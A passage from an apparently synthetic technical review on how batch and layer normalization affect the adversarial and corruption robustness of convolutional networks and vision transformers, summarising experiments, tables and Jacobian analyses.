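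In each pair, BN raised clean accuracy and lowered accuracy under noise and both attacks. Under ℓ∞ PGD, BN lowered accuracy by about 17 points for the VGGs and about 5 for the WideResNet. The Fixup network still had one BN layer before its classifier, so the WideResNet rows compare many BN layers with one. These rows may understate the effect, because a single BN layer greatly reduced robustness in the digit experiment described below.

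Galloway and colleagues used a 20-step attack with a radius of ε = 0.03, measured on the preprocessed inputs. In raw pixels, that radius equals about 3.8 grey levels on SVHN and 1.9 on CIFAR-10, so the robust accuracies on the two datasets aren't comparable. The attack used the same radius on both versions of a network, so comparing them is fair.

The ℓ2 results for VGG8 on CIFAR-10 are unreliable. For an image with d pixel values, any perturbation δ satisfies

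$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \sqrt{d}\, \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty$$

Galloway and colleagues set the ℓ2 radius to $\sqrt{d}$ times the ℓ∞ radius, so the ℓ2 attacker could use any perturbation the ℓ∞ attacker could. A fully effective ℓ2 attack would therefore have left the network without BN with at most 52.9% accuracy. The attack they ran left it with 65.6%, so it must have been much weaker than the worst case.

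The ℓ∞ results are more reliable. On a 16-layer VGG with BN, doubling the number of steps and halving their size lowered robust accuracy only from 28.9% to 28.5%. On SVHN, a weaker attack raised accuracy by four or five points for the versions with and without BN, but the gap between them remained 17 points. Galloway and colleagues state that the work is "not intended as a formal security evaluation". They used neither random restarts nor an ensemble of attacks, so the gaps are more trustworthy than the absolute accuracies.

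They also checked whether a higher learning rate would help BN. They trained for up to 350 epochs, starting at a rate of 0.1 with BN, ten times the rate in the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison. BN still lowered accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD by 15 points at 8 layers, 10 at 11 layers and 12 at 13 layers. The drop at 8 layers is close to the 17 points at equal learning rates, so the learning rate alone is unlikely to explain it.

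Depth mattered about as much as BN in this experiment. Without BN, going from 8 to 13 layers reduced robust accuracy from 55.6% to 40.3%. The 16- and 19-layer networks, which could be trained only with BN, reached about 29% and 30%. BN could therefore also reduce robustness indirectly, by making it possible to train deeper, less robust networks.

### Pretrained networks on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Galloway and colleagues used pretrained VGGs from torchvision, a public model library that offers each depth with and without BN. They measured top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true label is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. At a radius of about 0.6 grey levels, BN lowered top-5 accuracy by 8.5 to 11 points at all four depths. For the 16-layer VGG, it fell from 32.8% to 22.0%. Top-1 accuracy, which counts only the highest-scoring class, was already much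 lower without BN and fell by 2.4 to 4.2 points.

The library did not publish these models' training settings, so nobody can confirm that each pair differs only in BN. Comparing different architectures is a poor way to detect BN's effect. In the same experiment, DenseNet-121, which has BN, kept 34.8% top-5 accuracy, more than three of the four VGGs without BN.

Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Architectural Modifications on Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, retested pretrained VGGs. To control for clean accuracy, they used 1,000 images, one per ImageNet class, that all the study's models had classified correctly. BN raised the attack success rate by 3.9 points under FGSM (the one-step gradient attack of Goodfellow and colleagues), 0.6 points under PGD and 1.8 points under the Carlini–Wagner attack. The effect is in the same direction as in the earlier result but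 much smaller. A floor effect may explain the small gap under PGD.

*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports the same trade-off. Removing BN layers from convolutional networks made them more robust but noticeably reduced their test accuracy and made training harder.

### Random noise and other corruptions

BN makes networks more vulnerable to image noise as well as to adversarial attacks. Galloway and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths each. On images with Gaussian noise, BN reduced accuracy from 65.6% to 56.4% for the 8-layer VGG and from 64.5% to 43.6% for the 13-layer one. Networks with BN did worse on every type of noise at every strength.

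The effect was much smaller across all 19 corruptions, where BN raised the average error by only about two points. The WideResNet even did better with BN on snow, spatter and changes in contrast.

Later experiments suggest that part of the loss under corruption comes from BN's running statistics. A ResNet-50 in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) scored 74.0% on CIFAR-10-C with BN and 83.2% with IN. Correcting the BN statistics for the corrupted images raised the BN score to 83.1%. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) also found BN well behind GN and IN on CIFAR-10-C, but ahead of both after a similar correction. Noise tests are therefore a poor substitute for attacks when comparing normalization layers, because a network can lose accuracy under noise for a reason that is easy to fix.

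### Weight decay and image size

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, also changes robustness, and developers often reduce it when they use BN. Galloway and colleagues studied it while testing a conjecture by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues that networks become more vulnerable as images get larger. The reasoning is easiest to see in a linear classifier with score $w \cdot x$. An ℓ∞ attack can shift this score by up to

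$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

More pixels add more terms to the sum, so the attack gets stronger unless the weights shrink. Doubling an image's width and height by copying pixels turns each pixel into four, and dividing every weight by four then gives the same score and vulnerability as before. Larger images are therefore not inherently easier to attack, but training has to produce the smaller weights, which weight decay encourages.

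Galloway and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by enlarging the images. Without weight decay, a linear classifier attacked at 84×84 pixels kept about a tenth of the robust accuracy it had at 28×28. With weight decay matched to the image size, it kept 96%.

They then trained a small network with two hidden layers and gave one version a single BN layer. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the attack at ε = 0.1.

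| Image width | Weight decay | Clean, no BN | Clean, BN | Attacked, no BN | Attacked, BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | No | 98.0 | 97.9 | 66.7 | 22.9 |
| 56 | No | 98.2 | 98.2 | 53.2 | 8.6 |
| 84 | No | 98.3 | 98.3 | 47.6 | 6.1 |
| 56 | Yes | 97.6 | 96.2 | 87.9 | 66.2 |
| 84 | Yes | 97.0 | 93.3 | 87.9 | 65.1 |

In the first three rows, clean accuracy is almost identical with and without BN, so it can't explain BN's effect there. At the original image size, one BN layer lowered accuracy under attack by 44 points. This is the study's clearest evidence that BN itself reduces robustness, although it comes from a tiny network and an easy dataset.

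Weight decay narrowed the gap to about 22 points. At a width of 56, it raised the BN version's robust accuracy from 8.6% to 66.2%, above the 53.2% of the network with neither BN nor weight decay. A comparison that changes both BN and weight decay could therefore make BN appear to improve robustness when it actually reduces it. Weight decay also made robust accuracy nearly independent of image size, with or without BN.

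### Replacing batch normalization with other types

Removing batch normalization shows that it does harm, but not whether layer, group or instance normalization would do better. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) made the most direct comparison in convolutional networks in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*. They tested seven combinations of network and dataset under standard training, comparing versions without normalization to versions with each of four types.

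The attack was PGD with 20 steps and an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, measured on pixel values from 0 to 1. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and network | None | BN | LN | GN | IN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG11 | 63.9 | 51.2 | 56.8 | 56.4 | 45.8 |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 62.2 | 52.9 | 59.6 | 59.5 | 47.4 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 51.3 | 39.3 | 42.4 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 34.0 | 28.6 | 28.9 | 26.7 | 13.4 |
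| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 29.2 | 9.2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 10.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 30.4 | 16.8 | 19.7 | 19.8 | 14.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 19.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 13.7 |

The version without normalization was the most robust in every row. Its lead over the best normalized version ranged from 2.7 points (VGG16 on SVHN) to 18.4 points (ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10).

LN did better than BN in five rows, by as much as 6.7 points on SVHN, and worse with both ResNet-50s. The table has one result per network and no error bars, so small differences, such as the 0.3-point lead of LN over BN for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, could easily be chance. IN was the least robust type in every row except one.

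The robustness gap between normalized and unnormalized networks remains after accounting for differences in clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the ResNet-50 had clean accuracies of 71.6% without normalization, 76.5% with BN, 71.1% with LN and 74.7% with GN. The attack left 39% of the correct predictions intact without normalization, 25% with BN, 24% with LN and 27% with GN (robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy). The comparison between LN and no normalization is especially useful because their clean accuracies are nearly equal.

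The switch from batch statistics to running statistics may contribute to BN's harm in some networks, but it can't be the whole explanation. If it were, LN and GN should have restored the lost robustness. GN recovered 6.6 of the 9.3 points lost with BN for VGG16 on SVHN, but only 0.8 of 8.5 for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

*Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) found a similar division between networks with and without normalization, though it measured memorization rather than adversarial robustness. In ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with partly wrong labels, BN, LN, GN and IN each made the network memorize more of those labels than it did without normalization.

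### When a weak attack reverses the result

Whether BN appears to help or harm robustness can depend on the strength of the attack. In a separate experiment, Benz and colleagues compared networks with and without BN across nine combinations of network and dataset, each under four iterative attacks. BN lowered robust accuracy in all 36 cases. Under the weaker FGSM attack at ε = 4/255, however, BN appeared to improve robustness on CIFAR-10, raising accuracy from 23.3% to 51.3% for VGG16 and from 28.2% to 38.1% for the ResNet-50.

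A one-step attack relies on the loss rising in a straight line from the clean image. Benz and colleagues found that the gradient changes direction more quickly in networks with BN, so a single large step fails more often. The FGSM results therefore reflect a failure of the attack. Juraev and colleagues found BN more vulnerable under FGSM, so the reversal is not universal. A one-step attack is still unsuitable for comparing normalization layers.

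The radius also matters. On ImageNet at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, the ResNet-50 kept 2.2% accuracy without normalization and 0.5% with BN, both close to zero. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, the same networks kept 28.0% and 19.5%.

### Why another experiment ranked batch normalization first

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Random Normalization Aggregation for Adversarial Defense*, seem to contradict these findings. They compared BN, LN, GN, IN and a hybrid of BN and GN on CIFAR-10, using seven-step PGD. BN was the most robust under both standard and adversarial training.

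The result for standard training is hard to assess because Dong and colleagues show it only as a heatmap and do not state the radius. At 8/255, the radius in their other CIFAR-10 experiments, networks with standard training would normally keep almost no accuracy. The attack's seven steps may also be too few, since BN looks much better under a one-step attack.

Their evidence from adversarial training is stronger and includes tests with AutoAttack. The next table compares it with the standard training results from Benz and colleagues. Both columns show robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent.

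| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 |
| Radius | ℓ2, 0.25 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
| Attack | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
| No normalization | 29.2 | Not tested |
| BN | 9.2 | 47.7 |
| LN | 7.2 | 41.5 |
| GN | 6.4 | 41.8 |
| IN | 10.8 | 38.3 |

The two experiments agree more than their main conclusions suggest. BN was more robust than LN and GN in both, and LN and GN were within a point of each other. The main difference is IN, which was the most robust normalized version under standard training and the least robust under adversarial training. Dong and colleagues did not test a network without normalization. The left column shows that BN can be more robust than LN and GN and still be much less robust than no normalization.

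BN's lead under adversarial training is fairly consistent. In the other tests by Dong and colleagues, which used a WideResNet and CIFAR-100, BN beat LN by 2.7 to 5.8 points under AutoAttack. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) compared BN, GN and IN on three datasets with three runs each. BN had the best average rank, although GN was slightly ahead under PGD on CIFAR-10 (55.8% to 55.4%). BN's largest lead was on a reduced version of ImageNet, but it is weak evidence about robustness because the network with IN had only 17% clean accuracy there, compared with 42% for BN.

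BN harms robustness under standard training but may not under adversarial training. Benz and colleagues found that adding BN to a ResNet-18 trained only on adversarial images did not change its robust accuracy, but *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) argues for leaving BN out.

For convolutional networks, the best choice depends on the training method. Under standard training, removing BN raised robust accuracy by 5 to 20 points in the seven comparisons by Benz and colleagues, while the effect of replacing BN with LN ranged from a 2-point loss to a 7-point gain. Under adversarial training, replacing BN with LN reduced robust accuracy in every network that Dong and colleagues tested.

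## Explaining the loss of robustness, and which explanations reach layer normalization

Removing batch normalization (BN) makes convolutional networks with standard training more robust, but researchers disagree about why. The reason matters for vision transformers (ViTs) because layer normalization (LN) shares only some of BN's properties. Researchers have attributed the loss of robustness to BN's running statistics, gradients that grow with depth, the type of decision boundary BN favours, and a greater reliance on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but can be reversed by a small perturbation.

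### Running statistics that no longer fit

Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, attribute the loss of robustness to BN's running statistics. BN collects these from clean training images, but an attack shifts the mean and variance of the channels, so BN subtracts the wrong mean and divides by the wrong standard deviation. To check for this shift, they attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD and compared each attacked batch's statistics with the stored ones in a ResNet-20. The statistics differed, largely in the same channels from batch to batch.

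They then replaced the running statistics with those of the attacked test batch, usually 128 images, without retraining. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and network | Clean, running | Clean, batch | PGD, running | PGD, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ResNet-20 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 7.7 | 69.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 92.1 | 87.2 | 23.1 | 46.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 93.6 | 89.1 | 29.1 | 55.1 |
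| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 93.6 | 91.4 | 53.7 | 57.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 62.7 | 63.5 | 4.4 | 19.0 |

In experiments by Awais and colleagues, using batch statistics reduced the vulnerability but did not eliminate it, though their paper concludes that it "disappears". The ImageNet network's accuracy still fell from 63.5% to 19.0% under attack, and VGG16 gained only four points.

Even these gains may be too large, because batch statistics require a different attack. Suppose m values in a channel share the batch mean and standard deviation $\sigma_B$, and let $\hat{x}_i$ be the normalized value at position i. The output at position i then depends on the input at every position j:

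$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma_B}\left(\mathbb{1}[i=j] - \frac{1}{m} - \frac{\hat{x}_i\hat{x}_j}{m}\right)$$

If an attack raises the whole channel by the same amount in every image, the batch mean rises equally and the output doesn't change. An attack computed with running statistics would miss this cancellation and make shifts that have no effect. An adapted attack would differentiate through the batch mean and standard deviation and optimize all the images together. Awais and colleagues list only standard attacks and don't say that their gradients passed through the batch statistics, so the true robust accuracies could be much lower than reported.

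Batch statistics also change the threat model, because each prediction now depends on the other images in the batch. If an attacker submits one image among 127 clean ones, the statistics barely change, so BN would hardly correct for the attack. An attacker who controls many of the images could change the predictions for the rest. With very small batches, accuracy drops sharply even without an attack.

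More basically, the experiment shows that recomputing statistics can undo part of an attack, but not that the stored statistics made the network vulnerable. A network without BN also has fixed weights and biases that fit clean images, and attacks shift its activations too. A trained BN layer can even be merged into the preceding convolution without changing any prediction. A fairer test would apply the same correction to a network trained without BN. If that network gained as much, BN's running statistics would not be the cause.

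Awais and colleagues also cite adversarial training as evidence, because BN's running statistics then include attacked images and should fit them better. On CIFAR-10, switching to batch statistics raised accuracy under PGD by a relative 102% after standard training, but by only 31% after training on both clean and attacked images. This comparison is misleading because the second network started from a higher accuracy. A gain of 23.5 points is 102% of a starting accuracy of 23.1%, but only 47% of a starting accuracy of 50%.

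LN has no running statistics, so it should avoid the harm if outdated statistics are the cause. Awais and colleagues found some support for this on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under PGD was 30.1% with LN, 29.0% without normalization and 23.8% with BN. But in the larger comparison by Benz and colleagues, networks with LN were always less robust than networks without normalization, which outdated statistics cannot explain.

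### RobustNorm

Awais and colleagues proposed a replacement for BN called RobustNorm. It divides by a power of the range instead of the standard deviation:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_B}{r_B^{\,p}}, \qquad r_B = \max_i x_i - \min_i x_i$$

They used p = 0.2. One version takes the mean from the running statistics, which makes the layer more usable with small batches.

On CIFAR-10, replacing BN with RobustNorm raised a ResNet-38's accuracy under PGD from 20.8% to 72.3%. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on the logits directly, accuracy rose only from 12.7% to 29.2%, so the gap between the two attacks widened from 8 points to 43. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed radius, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but such a large gap suggests that PGD may have failed to find adversarial examples that exist.

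The formula offers a possible reason. If a channel's values span a range of 32, RobustNorm divides them by $32^{0.2} = 2$, and they still span 16. Larger activations can produce larger logits, which weaken PGD on cross-entropy. RobustNorm needs a test with AutoAttack before anyone relies on it. A later journal article, *Adversarial Attacks and Batch Normalization* (Muhammad, Shamshad and Bae, 2023), describes RobustNorm more cautiously as "first steps towards a solution".

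### Gradients that grow with depth

Another explanation comes from mean field theory, which studies networks with random weights and infinitely wide layers. Averages over units are exact in such networks, so researchers can calculate how a gradient changes from one layer to the next. In *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019) showed that in fully connected networks with BN and no residual paths, the gradient before training grows exponentially from the output back to the input. With a larger gradient at the input, a small change to the image changes the loss more, so Galloway and colleagues cited this theory as a possible reason for their results.

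For ReLU and large batches, a short calculation gives the growth rate:

1. BN outputs values with mean 0 and variance 1. ReLU sets half of them to zero, which leaves a mean square of 1/2.
2. ReLU outputs are never negative, so different images have a component in common. The next BN layer subtracts it, and the remaining variance is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1/\pi) \approx 0.34$.
3. BN rescales this variance to 1, which multiplies the squared gradient by 1/0.34 ≈ 2.93. ReLU blocks half of the squared gradient.

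Each layer therefore multiplies the squared gradient norm by

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\tfrac{1}{2}(1-1/\pi)} = \frac{\pi}{\pi-1} \approx 1.467$$

Batch normalization removes what the images have in common and magnifies the differences between them. The gradient norm grows about 7-fold over 10 layers and about 14,000-fold over 50. In experiments on MNIST, Yang and colleagues could not train batch-normalized networks deeper than about 50 layers. In networks without normalization, developers can prevent this growth by choosing a suitable variance for the initial weights.

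The theory fits the robustness experiments poorly. It implies that BN should do more harm in deeper networks, but the losses that Galloway and colleagues measured did not grow between 8 and 13 layers. It also implies that larger batches should help, since the growth rate falls from about 1.70 at a batch size of 10 to 1.467 for very large batches, but in their experiments larger batches reduced robustness. A single BN layer also caused a large loss in their digit experiment, which growth over many layers cannot explain.

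The theory fits poorly partly because it describes networks before training. Yang and colleagues found that the gradients settled after a single training step. That step made the weights much larger where the gradients were largest. BN's derivative shrinks as its inputs grow, so the larger weights reduced the next gradients. In a 19-layer VGG trained on CIFAR-100, the ratio of gradients to weights was about the same in every layer after ten epochs.

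The assumption of infinite width is less of a problem. According to *On Bridging the Gap between Mean Field and Finite Width* (2022), the predictions become accurate after a few layers in fully connected networks of ordinary width with BN.

For LN, the same calculation gives a different answer. If LN takes BN's place before each ReLU, it normalizes the values within one example and never removes what different images have in common. The variance stays at 1/2, and the growth factor is

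$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1/2} = 1$$

The gradient then stays the same size. A ViT also differs from this simple network in other ways, including its residual paths, so this explanation gives no reason to expect LN to make a ViT fragile.

### Equal margins instead of large margins

BN may also change which decision boundary a network learns. *The Implicit Bias of Batch Normalization in Linear Models* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2023) proved that a linear classifier with BN converges to a uniform margin, where every training example gets the same score for its correct class. Without BN, training tends toward the maximum margin, which keeps the boundary as far as possible from the closest example.

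This happens because BN divides the scores by their spread across examples. That fixes the spread, so one example's score can rise only if another's falls, and the average loss is lowest when all the scores are equal.

For example, suppose one class contains the points (2, 0.1) and (4, 0.1), and the other contains (−2, −0.1) and (−4, −0.1). The classifier can give (2, 0.1) and (4, 0.1) equal scores only if it ignores the first feature, which puts its boundary just 0.1 from every point. The maximum-margin classifier also classifies every training example correctly, but its boundary is about 2.0 from the closest points, so an ℓ2 attacker would need a change 20 times as large.

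*Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) used this theory to explain an experiment with very long standard training. Without BN, accuracy under PGD kept rising long after clean accuracy had levelled off. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD reached about 60% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 after 4,000 epochs. With BN, longer training did not improve it.

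The 60% is hard to believe, since it exceeds the 46% that Mądry and colleagues got from adversarial training. The training loss was close to zero after about ten epochs, and further training can keep enlarging the logits. Haldar and colleagues attacked only with PGD, so their networks without BN may have become harder to attack with PGD without becoming more robust. Dividing the logits by a constant before the attack would be an easy way to check.

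The proof by Cao and colleagues does not extend to LN because it relies on a spread computed across examples. LN computes its statistics within one example, so it does not force a trade-off between the scores of different images. The proof also covers only linear models and a simple class of two-layer linear convolutional networks, so it may not describe deep networks with BN either.

### Non-robust features

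Benz and colleagues argue that normalization helps a network learn non-robust features. They treat a feature as a function f that turns an image into a number. With labels y = ±1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

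A non-robust feature helps predict the label on clean images but stops being reliable under adversarial perturbation. A model that learns more of these features gains clean accuracy and loses robust accuracy, as usually happens when batch normalization is added.

In *Why does batch normalization induce the model vulnerability on adversarial images?*, Kong, Liu and colleagues propose a related mechanism, in which BN gives trivial features more weight under attack. They consider the problem especially serious in medical images.

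Nobody can list a deep network's features, so Benz and colleagues used an indirect measure called local input gradient similarity (LIGS). It compares the direction of the loss gradient at an image with its direction at a slightly noisy copy:

$$\mathrm{LIGS} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y,\nu}\left[\frac{\nabla_x L(x,y)\cdot\nabla_x L(x+\nu,y)}{\lVert\nabla_x L(x,y)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_x L(x+\nu,y)\rVert}\right]$$

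The noise ν usually had a standard deviation of 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. A gradient similarity of 1 means that the noise doesn't change the gradient's direction, and a value near 0 means that even faint noise changes it almost completely.

In a ResNet-18 with standard training on CIFAR-10, LIGS fell as training progressed and was much lower with BN than without. Instance normalization (IN), LN and group normalization (GN) had similar effects. All four types also lowered LIGS in ResNets trained on ImageNet. Under adversarial training on CIFAR-10, LIGS stayed close to 1 with or without BN. Changes in width, depth, weight decay, learning rate and optimizer had much less effect.

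### Is gradient similarity a cause?

LIGS does not directly measure reliance on non-robust features. For example, a two-class linear classifier has a LIGS of exactly 1, however easy it is to fool, because its loss gradient points along the same line everywhere. LIGS also ignores the size of the gradient and the distance to the decision boundary, both of which affect robustness.

The best evidence that LIGS plays a causal role is an experiment in which Benz and colleagues added it to the training objective. Raising LIGS greatly increased robust accuracy and hardly changed clean accuracy. This suggests that a network can be fragile because its input gradient changes direction rapidly, but not that BN reduces robustness this way. Researchers could test that by training networks with and without BN to the same LIGS and checking whether the robustness gap remains.

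Their experiments with artificial datasets test the role of features more directly. In one dataset, the labels matched only non-robust features. A ResNet-18 without BN never exceeded the 10% accuracy expected from guessing, while the version with BN began to learn after about 25 epochs.

In another dataset, robust and non-robust features indicated different classes. With BN, the network's predictions first followed the robust features, reaching about 80% agreement with them, and later switched to the non-robust ones. Without BN, they followed the robust features throughout. This network did learn, so a general failure of training cannot explain the difference. But non-robust features may be harder to optimize, and the network without BN might have learned them too under other training settings.

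These two experiments compared only BN with no normalization, but a third included LN. For each of five VGG16 models, Benz and colleagues built images that reproduced the model's internal response to a picture of another class. They then measured how well the other four models recognized that class in these images. If robust features transfer better between models, the other models should do this better when the images come from a model that relies on robust features.

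| Model that supplied the features | Accuracy of the other four models |
|---|---|
| No normalization | 66–79% |
| LN | 52–61% |
| GN | 46–63% |
| BN | 46–59% |
| IN | 30–43% |

LN came closer to BN than to no normalization. After adversarial training, the model without normalization no longer had an advantage, and features from the BN model transferred best to every other model.

Of the explanations considered so far, only this one has direct evidence that LN is harmful too. However, that evidence comes from convolutional networks, and a ViT, which applies LN to each token separately, may learn different features.

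### How each layer changes a small perturbation

The explanations above concern what a network learns. Normalization also acts directly on a perturbation passing through it. This effect is described by the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. Multiplying the Jacobian by a small change in the input gives the approximate change in the output.

With a stored standard deviation $\sigma_c$ for each channel c, BN's Jacobian at test time is diagonal:

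$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x_c} = \frac{\gamma_c}{\sigma_c}, \qquad \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x_{c'}} = 0 \;\text{ for } c' \neq c$$

Each channel has a fixed gain, the factor by which the layer multiplies a change.

LN takes a token h with D entries and computes $\hat{h} = (h - \mu)/\sigma$, where μ and σ depend on h. Ignoring the small constant c, their derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial h_j} = \frac{1}{D}, \qquad \frac{\partial \sigma}{\partial h_j} = \frac{h_j-\mu}{D\sigma} = \frac{\hat{h}_j}{D}$$

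The quotient rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial \hat{h}_i}{\partial h_j} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(\mathbb{1}[i=j] - \frac{1}{D}\right) - \frac{h_i-\mu}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{\hat{h}_j}{D} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(\mathbb{1}[i=j] - \frac{1}{D} - \frac{\hat{h}_i\hat{h}_j}{D}\right)$$

If γ is the same for every entry, the whole Jacobian is

$$J_{\mathrm{LN}}(h) = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma(h)}\left(I - \frac{\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top}{D} - \frac{\hat{h}\hat{h}^\top}{D}\right)$$

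where I is the identity matrix and **1** is a vector of ones. The part in brackets removes any change along two directions, **1** and $\hat{h}$, and leaves the other D − 2 directions alone. The factor γ/σ(h) then scales what is left. If γ varies between entries, it multiplies each row separately.

The formula has the same structure as the one for BN with batch statistics, but uses the entries of one token instead of values from a batch. LN therefore corrects for some shifts at test time without other images. Ordinary white-box attacks already differentiate through μ(h) and σ(h), so they need no adaptation.

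Take the token h = (0, 0, 2, 2) with γ = 1. Its mean and standard deviation are both 1, so $\hat{h}$ = (−1, −1, 1, 1). Consider three perturbations:

- Adding (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) raises the mean by 0.1 and leaves the output unchanged.
- Adding (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1), a change along $\hat{h}$, raises σ to 1.1 and also leaves the output unchanged. With the constant c included, a tiny effect remains.
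- Adding (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0) changes the output by about (0.10, −0.10, 0, 0), so it passes with a gain of 1.

A BN layer with a stored mean and standard deviation of 1 would pass all three perturbations with a gain of 1.

If the token shrinks to h = (0, 0, 0.02, 0.02), the normalized output is still (−1, −1, 1, 1), but σ is 0.01, so the gain is about 100, whereas the BN layer's gain would still be 1. A perturbation of only (0.001, −0.001, 0, 0) now changes the output by about (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0). Adding (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0), as before, gives an output of about (1.26, −1.54, 0.14, 0.14), which barely resembles the original.

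In a real ViT, the gain matters much more than the two missing directions. The tokens of a Base model have 768 entries, so a random perturbation keeps on average 766/768, or 99.7%, of its squared length before scaling. An attacker can also avoid the two directions while giving up almost nothing. Halving σ, however, doubles the gain in every other direction.

The constant c limits the gain to γ/√c, which is about 316 for γ = 1 and c = 0.00001, so a bound that covers every possible token is very loose. A researcher can find out how large the gain gets in a particular ViT by recording σ for each token at every LN layer on clean images. If successful attacks mostly work through tokens with a small σ, LN's variable gain probably contributes to the model's vulnerability.

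RMSNorm skips the mean subtraction, so it removes only one direction. Writing $\hat{a}$ for the token a divided by its root mean square, its Jacobian is

$$J_{\mathrm{RMS}}(a) = \frac{\gamma}{\mathrm{RMS}(a)}\left(I - \frac{\hat{a}\hat{a}^\top}{D}\right)$$

Unlike LN, RMSNorm can therefore let a uniform shift through. This shift is only one of 768 directions in each token, so the difference is likely to be small unless attacks tend to move tokens in that direction.

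### Why a smoother layer may not make a network more robust

Dong and colleagues used Jacobians like these to compare normalization layers. If g is the gradient of the loss at the output of a per-example layer and G is the number of values that share its statistics, the squared gradient norm at the input is

$$\frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2}\left(\lVert g\rVert^2 - \frac{\langle \mathbf{1}, g\rangle^2}{G} - \frac{\langle \hat{h}, g\rangle^2}{G}\right)$$

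For BN at test time, only the first term in the brackets remains. With equal γ, σ and g, the per-example layers LN, GN and IN therefore never have a larger gradient than BN. By their analysis, smaller groups make the loss even smoother, and IN has the smallest groups.

Dong and colleagues found that BN was the most robust type and IN the least after adversarial training, and Benz and colleagues found that IN was usually the least robust after standard training. If this kind of smoothness determined robustness, IN would be the most robust and BN the least.

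The formula fails as a prediction because trained networks do not have equal γ, σ and g. Each version learns its own weights, and later layers can make up for a smaller gain. A smaller gradient may not help anyway, because robustness also depends on the margin m(x), the score of the correct class minus that of its closest rival. For a small ℓ2 attack, the distance to the decision boundary is roughly

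$$r(x) \approx \frac{m(x)}{\lVert\nabla_x m(x)\rVert_2}$$

Suppose the margin is 2 and its gradient has norm 4, which gives a distance of 0.5. If the last LN and the classifier have no shifts, halving γ in that LN halves both the margin and the gradient norm. The gradient is now smaller, but the distance is still 0.5 and the same attacks succeed.

Smoothness can also refer to how the loss responds to changes in the weights rather than the image, and this kind of smoothness affects training. In a ResNet-18, Benz and colleagues found that BN made the loss smoother with respect to the weights but made the gradient with respect to the image change direction faster. Easier training may give the network more opportunity to learn non-robust features. This cannot be the full explanation, however, because IN, LN and GN also lowered LIGS in that network without smoothing the loss in the same way.

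## Comparing vision transformers with convolutional networks

The first comparisons found vision transformers (ViTs) much more robust to adversarial attacks than convolutional networks. The gap shrank when researchers matched the networks' size and training data, and it sometimes disappeared under adversarial training. Such comparisons can't isolate the effect of layer normalization (LN), but they can test claims about it, because some convolutional networks use LN and some transformers with LN are as vulnerable as a ResNet.

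### Public checkpoints

Shao and colleagues attacked public ImageNet checkpoints with 40-step PGD and with AutoAttack, using 1,000 test images. Besides ViTs and ResNets, they tested four newer designs:

- DeiT has the architecture of a ViT but trains on ImageNet alone, with heavy data augmentation.
- Swin is a transformer that restricts attention to small windows of the image.
- MLP-Mixer replaces attention with small fully connected networks that mix information between patches.
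- ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows LN, GELU, larger filters and a patch stem from transformers.

The table gives accuracy in percent at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level.

| Checkpoint | Normalization | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | LN | 77.6 | 55.4 | 48.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | LN | 75.7 | 48.9 | 39.8 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | LN | 73.8 | 41.9 | 34.5 |
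| DeiT-S/16 | LN | 77.7 | 48.9 | 30.2 |
| ConvNeXt-S | LN | 82.7 | 42.4 | 15.9 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | BN | 77.6 | 28.2 | 13.2 |
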